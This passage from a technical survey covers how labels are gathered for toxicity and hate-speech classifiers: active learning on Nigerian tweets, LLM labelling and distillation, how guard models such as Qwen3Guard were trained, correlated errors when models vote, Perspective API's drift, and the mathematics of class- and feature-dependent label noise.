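After three rounds, active learning had improved average precision more than random selection had in every category. The size of the improvement is uncertain for the rarest categories, because the validation set had about 5,500 texts and, if OpenAI drew them at random, only about two were hateful threats.

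### Keywords and active learning on Nigerian Twitter

Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NAIJAHATE*, compared keyword selection with active learning and tested the resulting classifiers on random tweets. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from users in Nigeria and drew two separate random samples of 100 million, one for finding training tweets and one for testing.

For the keyword part, they combined 89 hate words with names for twelve groups, such as Muslims, women and the Igbo, and took up to four tweets for each pairing of word and group. They also added 50 random tweets mentioning each group, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate. This *stratified* set had 1,607 tweets, about a third of them hateful.

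They then used the stratified set as the seed for 25 rounds of certainty sampling, with 100 tweets per round. Taking only the highest-scoring tweets would have produced many similar ones, so they divided the top 10 million into five bands by rank (the top 1,000, the next 9,000, and so on) and drew equally from each. For the first ten rounds they searched only tweets that named one of the groups, and then they searched the whole sample.

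About a quarter of the actively chosen tweets were hateful, slightly fewer than in the stratified set, but they were much more varied. Of the hateful tweets, 72.5% contained none of the original keywords, compared with 7.5% in the stratified set and 93.8% in a random sample. Even a list of this size therefore misses most hate on Nigerian Twitter. Tonneau and colleagues also trained models on equal numbers of tweets from each set, with the same share of hate. Across the models they tried, the actively chosen tweets gave better average precision on random tweets.

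The researchers trained the final classifiers on both sets together, then tested them on held-out tweets from those sets, on 1,965 tweets that ten models had scored highly, and on 29,999 random tweets. The figures are average precision for hateful tweets.

| Classifier | Held-out tweets | High-scoring tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, pretrained on English tweets | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
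| NaijaXLM-T, pretrained on Nigerian tweets | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Perspective, identity-attack score | not tested | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, without training examples | not tested | 0.60 | 0.03 |

GPT-3.5 is long outdated, but every classifier did worse in the third column than in the first two. A large part of the drop comes from the base rate, since only 0.16% of the random tweets were hateful. The 1% of random tweets that NaijaXLM-T scored highest contained 60% of the hateful ones, a precision of about 10%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be 97% on a test set in which 30% of tweets were hateful.

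The random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, so all these estimates are rough. From sampling error alone, the 60% recall could really be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. To cover the top 1%, moderators would have to read about 9,200 tweets a day, which a small team could do. Reading ten times as many would raise recall only to 76%.

### Posts that nobody sees

That last figure also shows that active learning can miss hateful posts the classifier scores low. Certainty sampling drew from the top 10% of scores, but roughly 12 of the 49 hateful tweets in the random sample (about 24%) fell below the final classifier's top 10%. More rounds of the same procedure would probably not have reached most of them.

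Any method that chooses posts by score has this problem. In the entropy example, the politely worded stereotype had a probability of 0.04. Uncertainty sampling skips it because the classifier is confident, and certainty sampling skips it because the score is low. Annotators never see the post, so no label corrects the classifier, which will probably give similar posts low scores in the next round too. New labels on other posts can raise the score, but only if those posts have something in common with this one.

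Boosted sampling leaves the same post out of its extra batch because the post has no offensive word. Pooling would include it if even one classifier gave it a high score, so it helps to use many different classifiers. Rahman and colleagues warn that a high threshold, or a small set of similar models, leaves hateful posts unjudged. Their own 25 classifiers were more alike than one might expect from so many, because at least four of the five training datasets came from keyword searches.

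The seed can also lead annotators to the wrong posts. Tonneau and colleagues found that, on Nigerian tweets, a classifier trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to a Hausa greeting meaning "How are you?", because one of its words is spelled like an antisemitic slur in English. If that classifier were used to choose posts, annotators would spend part of the budget labelling greetings. They would correct those mistakes, but they wouldn't see the Nigerian insults that the classifier scored low because it didn't recognise them, so those errors would remain.

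### Keeping a random slice

A team can detect these gaps by choosing part of every batch at random. Suppose it labels 25 rounds of 1,000 posts and picks 10% of each round at random. If 1% of all posts are toxic, the 2,500 random posts will contain about 25 toxic ones. If a quarter of actively chosen posts are toxic, the team would have found about 625 by choosing those 2,500 actively too. It therefore ends up with about 600 fewer toxic examples, or about a tenth of what it could have collected.

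The random posts let the team estimate the base rate, here between about 0.7% and 1.5%, and how much its selection rule misses. If 10 of the 25 toxic posts had scores too low for the rule ever to choose them, the rule is missing about 40% of toxic posts, though with so few cases the true figure could be from 23% to 59%. The team can keep the random posts out of training and use them as a test set with a realistic base rate, or train on them, in which case a single politely worded stereotype may help the classifier find others.

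The random sample has to be larger when toxic posts are rarer. At the base rate on Nigerian Twitter, 2,500 random tweets would contain about four hateful ones, too few for a useful estimate. This is why Tonneau and colleagues used 83% of their labels on random tweets and still found only 49 hateful ones. Founta and colleagues used an even larger share, 87.5%, but included the random tweets in the dataset itself.

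The sample that people label can give some posts a higher chance of selection than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses a model's scores to set each post's chance of selection, then corrects for the unequal chances to produce daily prevalence estimates with confidence intervals. The correction works only if even the lowest-scoring posts have some chance of selection.

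### Language models that choose the posts

Language models can now do much of the search for posts to label. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that use them to select examples for labelling or to write new ones. The obstacle used to be the cost of running a large model on every post. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024) reduced this cost by grouping similar ads, having a language model review one ad per group, and applying its decision to the rest. This cut the number of reviews more than a thousandfold and found twice as many violations as an older type of model. However, one wrong decision mislabels a whole group.

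The blog post *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes a later Google method for choosing which examples experts label. A language model first labels a large pool of examples. Software then clusters them and finds where the "violation" and "no violation" clusters overlap. Experts label only these confusing cases, and the model trains on their labels before the next round. Google reports needing up to 10,000 times less training data. Like uncertainty sampling, however, the method selects cases near the boundary, so it can miss abuse that the model confidently labels harmless.

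In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) looked for hostility towards immigrants in 277,902 German comments on political parties' TikTok videos. They first ran every comment through a language model, at a cost of about $6, and kept the 25,974 that mentioned immigration. They then simulated active learning on comments from this pool, starting with 30 labels and adding 50 in each of ten rounds.

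They tried four selection rules, two based on uncertainty and two on variety among the comments, and concluded that none reliably beat random selection. That is slightly too pessimistic about entropy, which beat random selection on all four classifiers when the labels came from people, by 0.2 to 2.6 points of macro-F1. With labels from the language model GPT-5.2, entropy was ahead on two classifiers, level on one and behind on one.

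The small gains fit Kirk and colleagues' finding that active learning helps most when abuse is rare. After filtering, about 22% of comments were hostile, so random selection already found plenty of them. Hakimi and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for unfiltered posts.

As with the other methods, annotators never see what the filter discards, so they can't catch its mistakes. To check for missed comments, Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read 500 of the discarded ones, and it found no reference to immigration in any of them. They acknowledge that a human check would be stronger, since two language models may overlook the same coded expressions. The sample is also small. Even if GPT-5.2 made no mistakes, up to about 0.6% of the 252,000 discarded comments, or some 1,500, could still refer to immigration. Among the comments the filter kept, GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 as hostile.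 If the 1,500 missed comments were all hostile too, the filter would have removed about a fifth of all hostile comments.

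## Large language models as labellers and as writers of examples

A language model that can pick out comments about immigration can also identify which of them are hostile, so a team can use it to label the whole collection. This is now a common form of weak supervision. The team writes its definition of toxicity as an instruction, uses a large model to label texts accordingly or generate new ones, and trains a much smaller classifier on the results. Developers call this *distillation*.

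The small classifier is worth training because large models are slow. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), even current *guard models*, which check chatbot prompts and replies, have 1 to 9 billion parameters and need seconds per text without a graphics processor. The recipe therefore uses one of them, Llama Guard 3, as the teacher for classifiers small enough to run on ordinary computers.

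### From a prompt to a trained classifier

Hakimi and colleagues ran the whole process on their German TikTok comments and compared it with human labelling:

1. They wrote their definition as two yes/no questions. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees or immigration policy? Does it portray these groups negatively, for example through stereotypes or calls for deportation? A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.
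2. GPT-5.2 answered both questions for all 25,974 comments that had passed the topic filter.
3. Six crowdworkers answered the same questions about 5,000 of these comments. At least three people labelled each of 1,200 comments, and the majority labels became the gold labels. The other 3,800 comments got one label each, for training.
4. Four small pretrained models trained on either the human labels or GPT-5.2's. Training stopped early if results on 15% of the gold labels no longer improved.
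5. The researchers tested every classifier on the remaining gold labels.

The table shows macro-F1, averaged over ten runs.

| Small model | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| *Cost of the labels* | *$316* | *$4* | *$28* |

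GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as an equal number of crowdworkers' labels. Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on all the labels GPT-5.2 could supply than when trained on the human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. Classifiers trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that the team ran on its own hardware, performed about as well as those trained on human labels.

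However, the "human labels" here are one crowdworker's opinion per comment, and pairs of crowdworkers agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.47). So GPT-5.2 matched a single crowdworker, which is a lower standard than careful annotation. The process also still needed human gold labels to decide when to stop training and to evaluate the result.

The classifiers trained on machine labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels had a confidence above 0.9 in 11 to 30% of their errors, and those trained on Qwen3.5's labels in 21 to 39%, compared with 2 to 14% for those trained on human labels. Some of this difference may come from training on more than six times as many comments. Moderators who review only low-confidence decisions would see a smaller share of these classifiers' errors.

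### How current safety classifiers got their labels

Guard models screen for dangerous instructions and other harms as well as toxicity, and their training sets have grown quickly. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists about 14,000 examples for the first Llama Guard in 2023, 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard in 2025 and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026.

Qwen3Guard's developers had several versions of their Qwen models label each text, then combined the votes using a small hand-labelled set as a reference. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 against human labels on a validation set. The team then refined the labels in two steps.

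The developers first looked for disputed cases. They split the data in half and trained a strict model and a loose model on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't trained on. If the strict model labelled a text unsafe and the loose one labelled it safe, the text became "controversial". The report states that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then describes the strict model as the one with extra safe examples, which is presumably a mistake.

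Users of Qwen3Guard can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The table gives the F1 of the 4-billion-parameter version on three sets of prompts.

| Test set | Trained without the extra class | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

The right mode raises scores on these sets by 5 to 10 points, and the wrong one lowers them by 2 to 11. Much of what looks like labelling error is therefore disagreement about what should count as toxic. The headline averages for Qwen3Guard use the better mode for each test set, but a new user needs some gold labels made under their own policy to know which mode that is.

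In the second step, models trained on one half of the data corrected the labels of the other half, with the larger Qwen3-32B as teacher. This raised average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points, much less than choosing the right mode did. For prompts in strict mode, the whole average gain came from ToxicChat, where F1 rose by 3.3 points, while the changes on the other six test sets cancelled out.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, began with 1.92 million labelled samples from public datasets. The language model GLM-5.1 labelled each one again as safe, unsafe or borderline. If the new label matched the old one, they kept the sample. If not, GLM-5.1 labelled it three more times. Samples with a split vote became "borderline". When the vote was unanimous for a new label, experts reviewed the sample and either confirmed the change or removed it from the dataset.

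This left 1,121,574 samples, or 58%, of which the team used 811,897 after balancing the classes. Under the published rules, a sample could leave the dataset only if experts rejected its new label. Experts would have had to reject nearly 800,000 labels by hand, so the team probably used another filter that it did not describe. The resulting classifier averaged an F1 of 0.886 on ten sets of prompts, compared with 0.852 for a Qwen3Guard model twice its size. The team's ablations varied the training stages and the use of written reasoning but not the relabelling, so it is unclear how much the cleaner labels contributed.

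In August 2026, Mistral AI released Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier. The technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), reports 54.1 million training samples, 45.2 million of them built from open text datasets. Each sample pairs a text with a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" There are fewer distinct texts than samples, because the developers paired the same text with many questions and duplicated the "yes" samples with new wording. Shieldstral's average F1 on text safety benchmarks is 84.9%, and Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* credits the training data for the small model's ability to beat larger ones.

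Shieldstral's developers used a language model to check the labels and removed samples where it disagreed. This gets rid of many wrong labels, but it can also remove correct ones that the language model was too weak to recognise. If an annotator rightly marked a polite stereotype as hateful and the model marked it as harmless, the classifier never trains on that example. DT-Guard's rules would instead send such a case to another vote. Neither procedure catches a stereotype that both the annotator and the language model marked as harmless.

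### Classifiers that read the policy

A team can also skip training and use a model that reads the policy each time it labels a text. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner.

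These figures look low because one mistake on any policy makes the whole answer wrong. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score 47%. On ToxicChat, which has one question to answer, the two models had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%.

OpenAI doesn't disclose in the report how it obtained the training labels. It acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A written policy is a quick substitute for such labels, but OpenAI recommends considering a dedicated classifier for complex risks.

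Newer models of this kind are small enough to use on live traffic. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained to apply whatever policy it receives instead of memorising one. Its successor, announced in Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), answers many policy questions in a single pass. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduces a 1.7-billion-parameter model that scores several categories at once, fast enough for live chat. A team using these models does not have to build its own dataset, but it still needs gold labels to check whether the model applies the policy as intended.

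### Sending only the doubtful texts to a language model

Another way to save money is to use a small classifier for the clear cases and send only the rest to a language model. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built this into CuratorKIT, with Detoxify, an open model that scores six kinds of toxicity, as the small classifier. The language model can assess texts whose highest Detoxify score is between 0.1 and 0.5. For clinical, legal or social-science texts, which often discuss sensitive subjects, they suggest raising the lower threshold to 0.2 so that fewer texts go to the language model.

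OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. Safety Reasoner is too slow for all content, so smaller classifiers choose what it assesses.

The gate works well if the small classifier's mistakes have middling scores. It can't correct confident mistakes, because the language model never receives those texts. If a collection contains 10,000 toxic texts and Detoxify scores 2,500 of them below the lower threshold of 0.1, recall can't exceed 75%, even with a perfect language model. Raising the lower threshold to 0.2 can only reduce that maximum.

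Implicit abuse is the most likely to pass the gate undetected. According to Detoxify's documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, Detoxify scores swearing as toxic regardless of tone or intent. The gate may therefore reject outright a friendly message that contains a swear word and accept a polite insult. A team can estimate these errors by having people label a random sample of the texts that the gate accepted or rejected without sending them to the language model.

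### Examples written by language models

When there are too few examples of some kind of abuse, a language model can write more. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues established this method for toxicity in 2022 with ToxiGen. They gave the 2020 language model GPT-3 lists of human-written sentences about a minority group and had it continue each list. They labelled the new sentence "toxic" if the sentences in the list were hateful and "benign" if they were neutral or positive. This produced about 274,000 statements about 13 groups, roughly half of them labelled toxic.

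Part of the dataset was generated with a toxicity classifier guiding GPT-3's choice of words. At each step, the program combined GPT-3's probabilities for likely next words with the classifier's score. With hateful prompts it favoured wording that the classifier scored as harmless, and with benign prompts it favoured wording scored as toxic. This produced examples that are difficult for that classifier, such as a stereotype in polite language.

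About 98% of ToxiGen's statements contain no slurs or swear words, so the dataset gave researchers far more implicit abuse than they could find with word lists. The benign half mentions the same groups, which makes classifiers less likely to treat a group's name as a sign of hate. Training on ToxiGen improved existing classifiers on three collections of human-written text. But the statements are mostly short, general claims about groups, without conversational context, and they reflect what GPT-3 had learned about prejudice by 2020.

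Later developers write matched pairs of unsafe and safe prompts. For Qwen3Guard, the unsafe prompt "How to make a bomb" is paired with the safe prompt "How to make a cake", so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag prompts just for containing "make". It could still learn to flag any prompt containing "bomb", so a question about how police disposed of a bomb would be a better counter-example. Qwen3Guard's developers also found that chatbots trained to be safe rarely wrote harmful replies, so they generated them with *base models*, which haven't had that training.

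Shieldstral's 4.4 million machine-written samples use a stricter contrast, in which a language model rewrites a harmless text so that it breaks one rule but not a closely related one. For example, the new text might break the rule on physical violence but not the one on kidnapping. The classifier must answer "yes" when asked about the first rule and "no" when asked about the second. Since the text is identical in both samples, the classifier can't get both answers right by reacting to alarming words alone.

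Synthetic text also differs from real posts in ways that a single score may not show. Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues examined 3,500 examples by hand in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (2024). Training on machine paraphrases of real posts could make classifiers more robust on other datasets, but the paraphrases often no longer fit the original label, and they mentioned specific identity groups much less often than the originals. A classifier trained on them could improve on average while getting worse at recognising attacks on a particular group.

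### How closely the labels match human ones

GPT-5.2's labels for the TikTok comments were useful for training, but they weren't very close to the crowd's. People confirmed only 61% of the comments that it had labelled hostile. GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of the whole pool hostile, while people would probably have labelled less than 21.7% of it hostile. That was the share they labelled hostile in the gold set, for which Hakimi and colleagues had deliberately chosen extra comments that GPT-5.2 considered hostile.

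*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports closer agreement on machine-written texts. The language model gpt-5-mini gave the same label as people to 86.4% of 7,838 texts. Most disagreements were over texts that the model labelled hateful and people did not (748 texts, against 270 the other way round). The model's recall was 0.918 and its precision was 0.817.

Those are good figures for a set in which nearly half the texts are hateful. But the model wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless texts. At that rate, if 1% of posts were hateful, only about 5% of the posts it flagged would be hateful. Its error rate on ordinary posts is probably lower, because most of them have nothing to do with the groups that hate speech attacks.

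A model's agreement with human labels can also be compared with how well people agree with one another. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), annotators labelled posts for six forms of hostility between groups and agreed with an average kappa of 0.643. The best language model tested, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.588 against the final human labels. The true gap may be wider, because the annotators had already resolved their disagreements and dropped the cases they couldn't settle, which should make the final labels easier to match than one person's.

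No labeller can agree with every annotator on a disputed post. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, the models' labels differed from the majority label on 30 to 45% of the comments on which human annotators disagreed. A randomly chosen annotator's label would differ from the majority label on a third of these comments.

Prompt wording can change the labels as much as the choice of model does. Hakimi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 a single question that combined topic and hostility. It labelled 7,847 comments hostile, 39% more than the 5,651 it labelled hostile with two separate questions. People confirmed 49% of the hostile labels from the single question, compared with 61% from the two questions. On comments about welfare and economic competition, the share labelled hostile fell from 62% with one question to 34% with two, close to the human rate.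 The single question apparently led the model to label comments hostile if they mentioned immigration and had a negative tone.

People had similar trouble with a single question. Their agreement in a pilot was barely above chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175), so the researchers split the question in two. The two-question prompt raised the trained classifiers' macro-F1 by 2 to 5 points with 3,800 labels, but with the full pool the results of the two prompts were within about 2 points of each other.

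Chakrabarti and colleagues cite earlier findings that small changes in a prompt make moderation decisions inconsistent. Before labelling a whole dataset, a team can measure this by running several versions of the prompt on the same posts and counting how many labels change. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) applies a similar test to 17 language models and hate speech in Bangla. Stable labels can still be wrong, so the team also needs to compare the labels from each version with gold labels.

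### Why voting does not remove shared errors

Asking several language models and taking the majority label often helps. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which studied harmful posts about US elections, found that voting generally brought labels closer to those of crowdworkers, especially when the models came from different families.

But all the models share some errors. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled far too many comments about border control as hostile, exceeding the human rate by 45 to 63 percentage points. This happened whichever prompt GPT-5.2 received and whether or not Qwen3.5 reasoned before answering. A majority vote among these four setups would have kept the error. The error barely affected the overall scores because few comments were about border control.

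Voting can raise accuracy while making such errors worse, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose five models label a set of posts. On 90% of the posts, each model is right with probability 0.8. The other 10% are implicit insults, which each model labels correctly with probability 0.3. Within each kind of post, the models err independently.

| | One model | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 80% | 94% |
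| Implicit insults | 30% | 16% |
| All posts | 75% | 86% |

Voting amplifies the answer most models tend to give, which is right for ordinary posts but wrong for implicit insults. Adding more models would push accuracy toward 100% on the ordinary posts and 0% on the insults, so overall accuracy would level off at 90%, the share of posts that are ordinary. A confidence filter would make the problem worse, because the models would agree on many of the wrong labels.

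There is also a formula for how much an extra vote is worth. If the errors of *N* models have an average correlation of ρ, then, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), their votes carry as much information as this many independent ones:

effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

When the correlation between models (ρ) is 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes and twenty are equivalent to 1.9. The equivalent number of votes can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the vote, which levels off as the number of models grows.

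*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answers, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Qwen3Guard's labels are particularly prone to shared errors because the label voting used only Qwen models, and another Qwen model corrected the result. Choosing models from different developers helps, but as models become more accurate, their remaining mistakes may overlap more.

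A majority vote among language models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

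Label models like Dawid and Skene's have the same weakness with language models as with rules that share a word list. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes a label model that also estimates which labellers tend to agree for reasons other than being right, and gives their agreement less weight. This prevents two nearly identical language models from outvoting a more independent one. As with rules, the label model can't correct an error that every labeller makes.

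### Perspective API as a source of labels

Researchers used Perspective in the same way for years before chatbots became common. Of the papers Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used its scores to filter training data for language models, and 61 used them to evaluate language models. The influential dataset RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentence openings labelled with Perspective scores. Researchers use it to test whether language models continue the sentences in a toxic way.

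Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't mention, so a long post with an insult at the end could be labelled harmless. Its published definition of toxicity also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the Jigsaw annotators whose labels were behind the scores could label a comment toxic if either part applied.

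Perspective's scores also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version in 2023, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known toxicity benchmark. Two datasets labelled with the same threshold can therefore have different labels if their creators queried Perspective at different times.

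Some researchers trained a model on Perspective's labels and then used Perspective to evaluate it. A model can score well on such a test by copying Perspective's mistakes, a problem that also arose with the committee that helped to choose its own test set. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the same thing happens when developers use Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to measure the model's toxicity.

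Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw considered new requests for access only until February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another service. After 31 December, nobody will be able to use Perspective to check old scores or label new texts. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains identifiers instead of the texts, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available.

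The obvious replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw published for three competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI may change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the model's name. For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with fixed versions. They also ask that anyone using a language model to judge toxicity publish its settings and prompts, and they prefer human labels for evaluation wherever possible.

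## What wrong labels do to a classifier

All of these labelling methods produce some wrong labels. *Label noise* means the differences between a dataset's labels and the labels that careful annotators would give under the same definition. A noise rate of 4% can be nearly harmless, or it can make a classifier miss an entire kind of abuse, depending on which posts have the wrong labels.

### Errors that depend only on the class

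The easiest noise to analyse is *class-conditional noise*, in which the chance of an error depends only on whether a post is toxic. Let *a* be the chance that a toxic post gets the label "harmless", and *b* the chance that a harmless post gets the label "toxic". Let *p* be the true probability that a post with a given text is toxic. This can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because the same words can be an insult in one conversation and a joke in another.

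A post can get the label "toxic" in two ways. Either it is toxic and the labeller is right, or it is harmless and the labeller is wrong:

noisy probability = (1 − *a*) × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p* + *b*

With enough training data, a classifier learns this noisy probability instead of *p*. As long as *a* + *b* is below 1, the noisy probability rises whenever *p* rises, so the classifier ranks texts in the same order as one trained on correct labels. AUC depends only on the ranking, so the best achievable AUC is also the same. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with the first proof that optimising AUC on such labels leads to the same classifier as optimising it on clean ones. If *a* + *b* equals 1, the labels carry no information, and if it is above 1, the ranking is reversed.

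The right cut-off does move, however. With correct labels, a post is more likely toxic than not when *p* is above 1/2. Putting *p* = 1/2 into the formula gives the matching point on the noisy scale:

new cut-off = (1 − *a* − *b*) / 2 + *b* = 1/2 + (*b* − *a*) / 2

Suppose a labeller misses 40% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, at random within each class. A classifier trained on these labels then needs a threshold of about 0.31 to flag the posts that are more likely toxic than not. If the team keeps the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags only posts whose true probability of being toxic is above 83%. Its scores also can't exceed 0.6, the share of toxic posts the labeller catches, so a moderation system with a fixed threshold of 0.7 would flag nothing, even though the classifier still ranks posts perfectly.

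The same problem affects training. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) explains that minimising the *balanced error*, the average of the error rates on the two classes, is robust to class-conditional noise, but minimising the number of errors is not.

If toxic and harmless posts are mislabelled at the same rate, the cut-off stays at 1/2, but the scores move towards the middle. With 20% of labels flipped, they range only from 0.2 to 0.8. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found a similar effect in a model that routes customer-support tickets. When they trained it on the original labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. When they replaced 20% of the labels at random, its average confidence was 12.3 points below its accuracy. Some of this drop may come from the final adjustment of the model's confidence,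 which also used wrong labels.

For random flips at a single rate η, Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a simple relation:

disagreement with the noisy labels = η + (1 − 2η) × true error rate

The classifier that disagrees least with the noisy labels is therefore the one with the fewest true errors. At a noise rate of η, the noise only shrinks the differences between classifiers, by the factor 1 − 2η, so it takes more data to tell them apart. The amount needed grows roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2η)², which means 1.2 times as much data at a noise rate of 4%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. A team with millions of weak labels has enough data for this, provided the label errors are random.

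### Three ways to be wrong on 4% of posts

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 1,000 are toxic, and 400 of those contain no abusive word. A labeller that marks only the 600 explicit posts as toxic and labels every other post non-toxic is wrong on 4% of posts. A model that fits these labels perfectly finds only 60% of the toxic posts, but it scores 100% if the team tests it on posts labelled the same way.

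Two other labellers could each make 400 errors at random. One misses 400 of the 1,000 toxic posts, regardless of wording. The other flips 4% of all labels, which affects 40 toxic posts and 360 harmless ones. If every post is clearly toxic or clearly harmless, and there is enough data to learn the noisy probabilities, a classifier trained on the first labeller's labels scores toxic posts 0.6 and harmless ones 0. With the second labeller's labels, the scores are 0.96 and 0.04. A threshold of 0.5 separates the classes perfectly in both cases.

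| | Misses all implicit abuse | Misses 40% of toxic posts at random | Flips 4% of labels at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Toxic posts the trained classifier finds | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| F1 on correct labels | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 on test labels of the same kind | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In the last row, the only flawed classifier gets the only perfect score.

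The labeller that misses implicit abuse produces *feature-dependent noise*, which is more common in some kinds of text than in others. The formula for the noisy probability still holds within each kind. For posts with abusive words, *a* is 0 and the classifier learns *p* correctly. For posts without them, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the noisy probability is 0 whatever *p* is, and the labels contain no information about implicit abuse.

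Real labellers are rarely this extreme. If one misses 70% of implicit abuse, an implicit post with probability *p* of being toxic has a probability of 0.3 × *p* of being labelled toxic. The implicit posts stay in the right order among themselves, but one that is certainly toxic scores 0.3, the same as an explicit post with a 30% chance of being toxic, so no single threshold suits both kinds.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the ranking survives a broad range of feature-dependent noise. Diochnos describes a well-studied version, Massart noise, in which the error rate may vary between texts but must stay below one half for every text. A word list violates that condition on implicit abuse, where it is wrong more often than right.

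This kind of noise is also hard to notice. With random flips, the rate at which the best classifier disagrees with the labels approaches the noise rate, so a team can use that disagreement to estimate how many labels are wrong. In the example above, the classifier agrees with every label from the word-based labeller, so the estimate would be zero.

### Errors that follow the word "you"

Language models make feature-dependent errors too. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared language models' labels with those of crowd raters on news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a second-person word such as "you" and 51% of those with four or more. The corresponding rates for a single crowd rater, judged against the others, were 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but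 not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

In the notation above, *b* rises more than fourfold as the number of second-person words in a comment increases. All seven language models in the study over-flagged comments with these words. A classifier trained on these labels would probably learn to treat addressing someone directly as a sign of toxicity, much as the committee of models that labeled SOLID relied on curse words.

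The errors would also have reversed a conclusion about how toxicity changes deeper in a thread. By the crowd's labels, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies, but by Haiku's labels it rose by 0.93 points. Deeper replies address someone more often, and rewriting "you" in the third person in a sample of the comments removed two thirds of the false rise.

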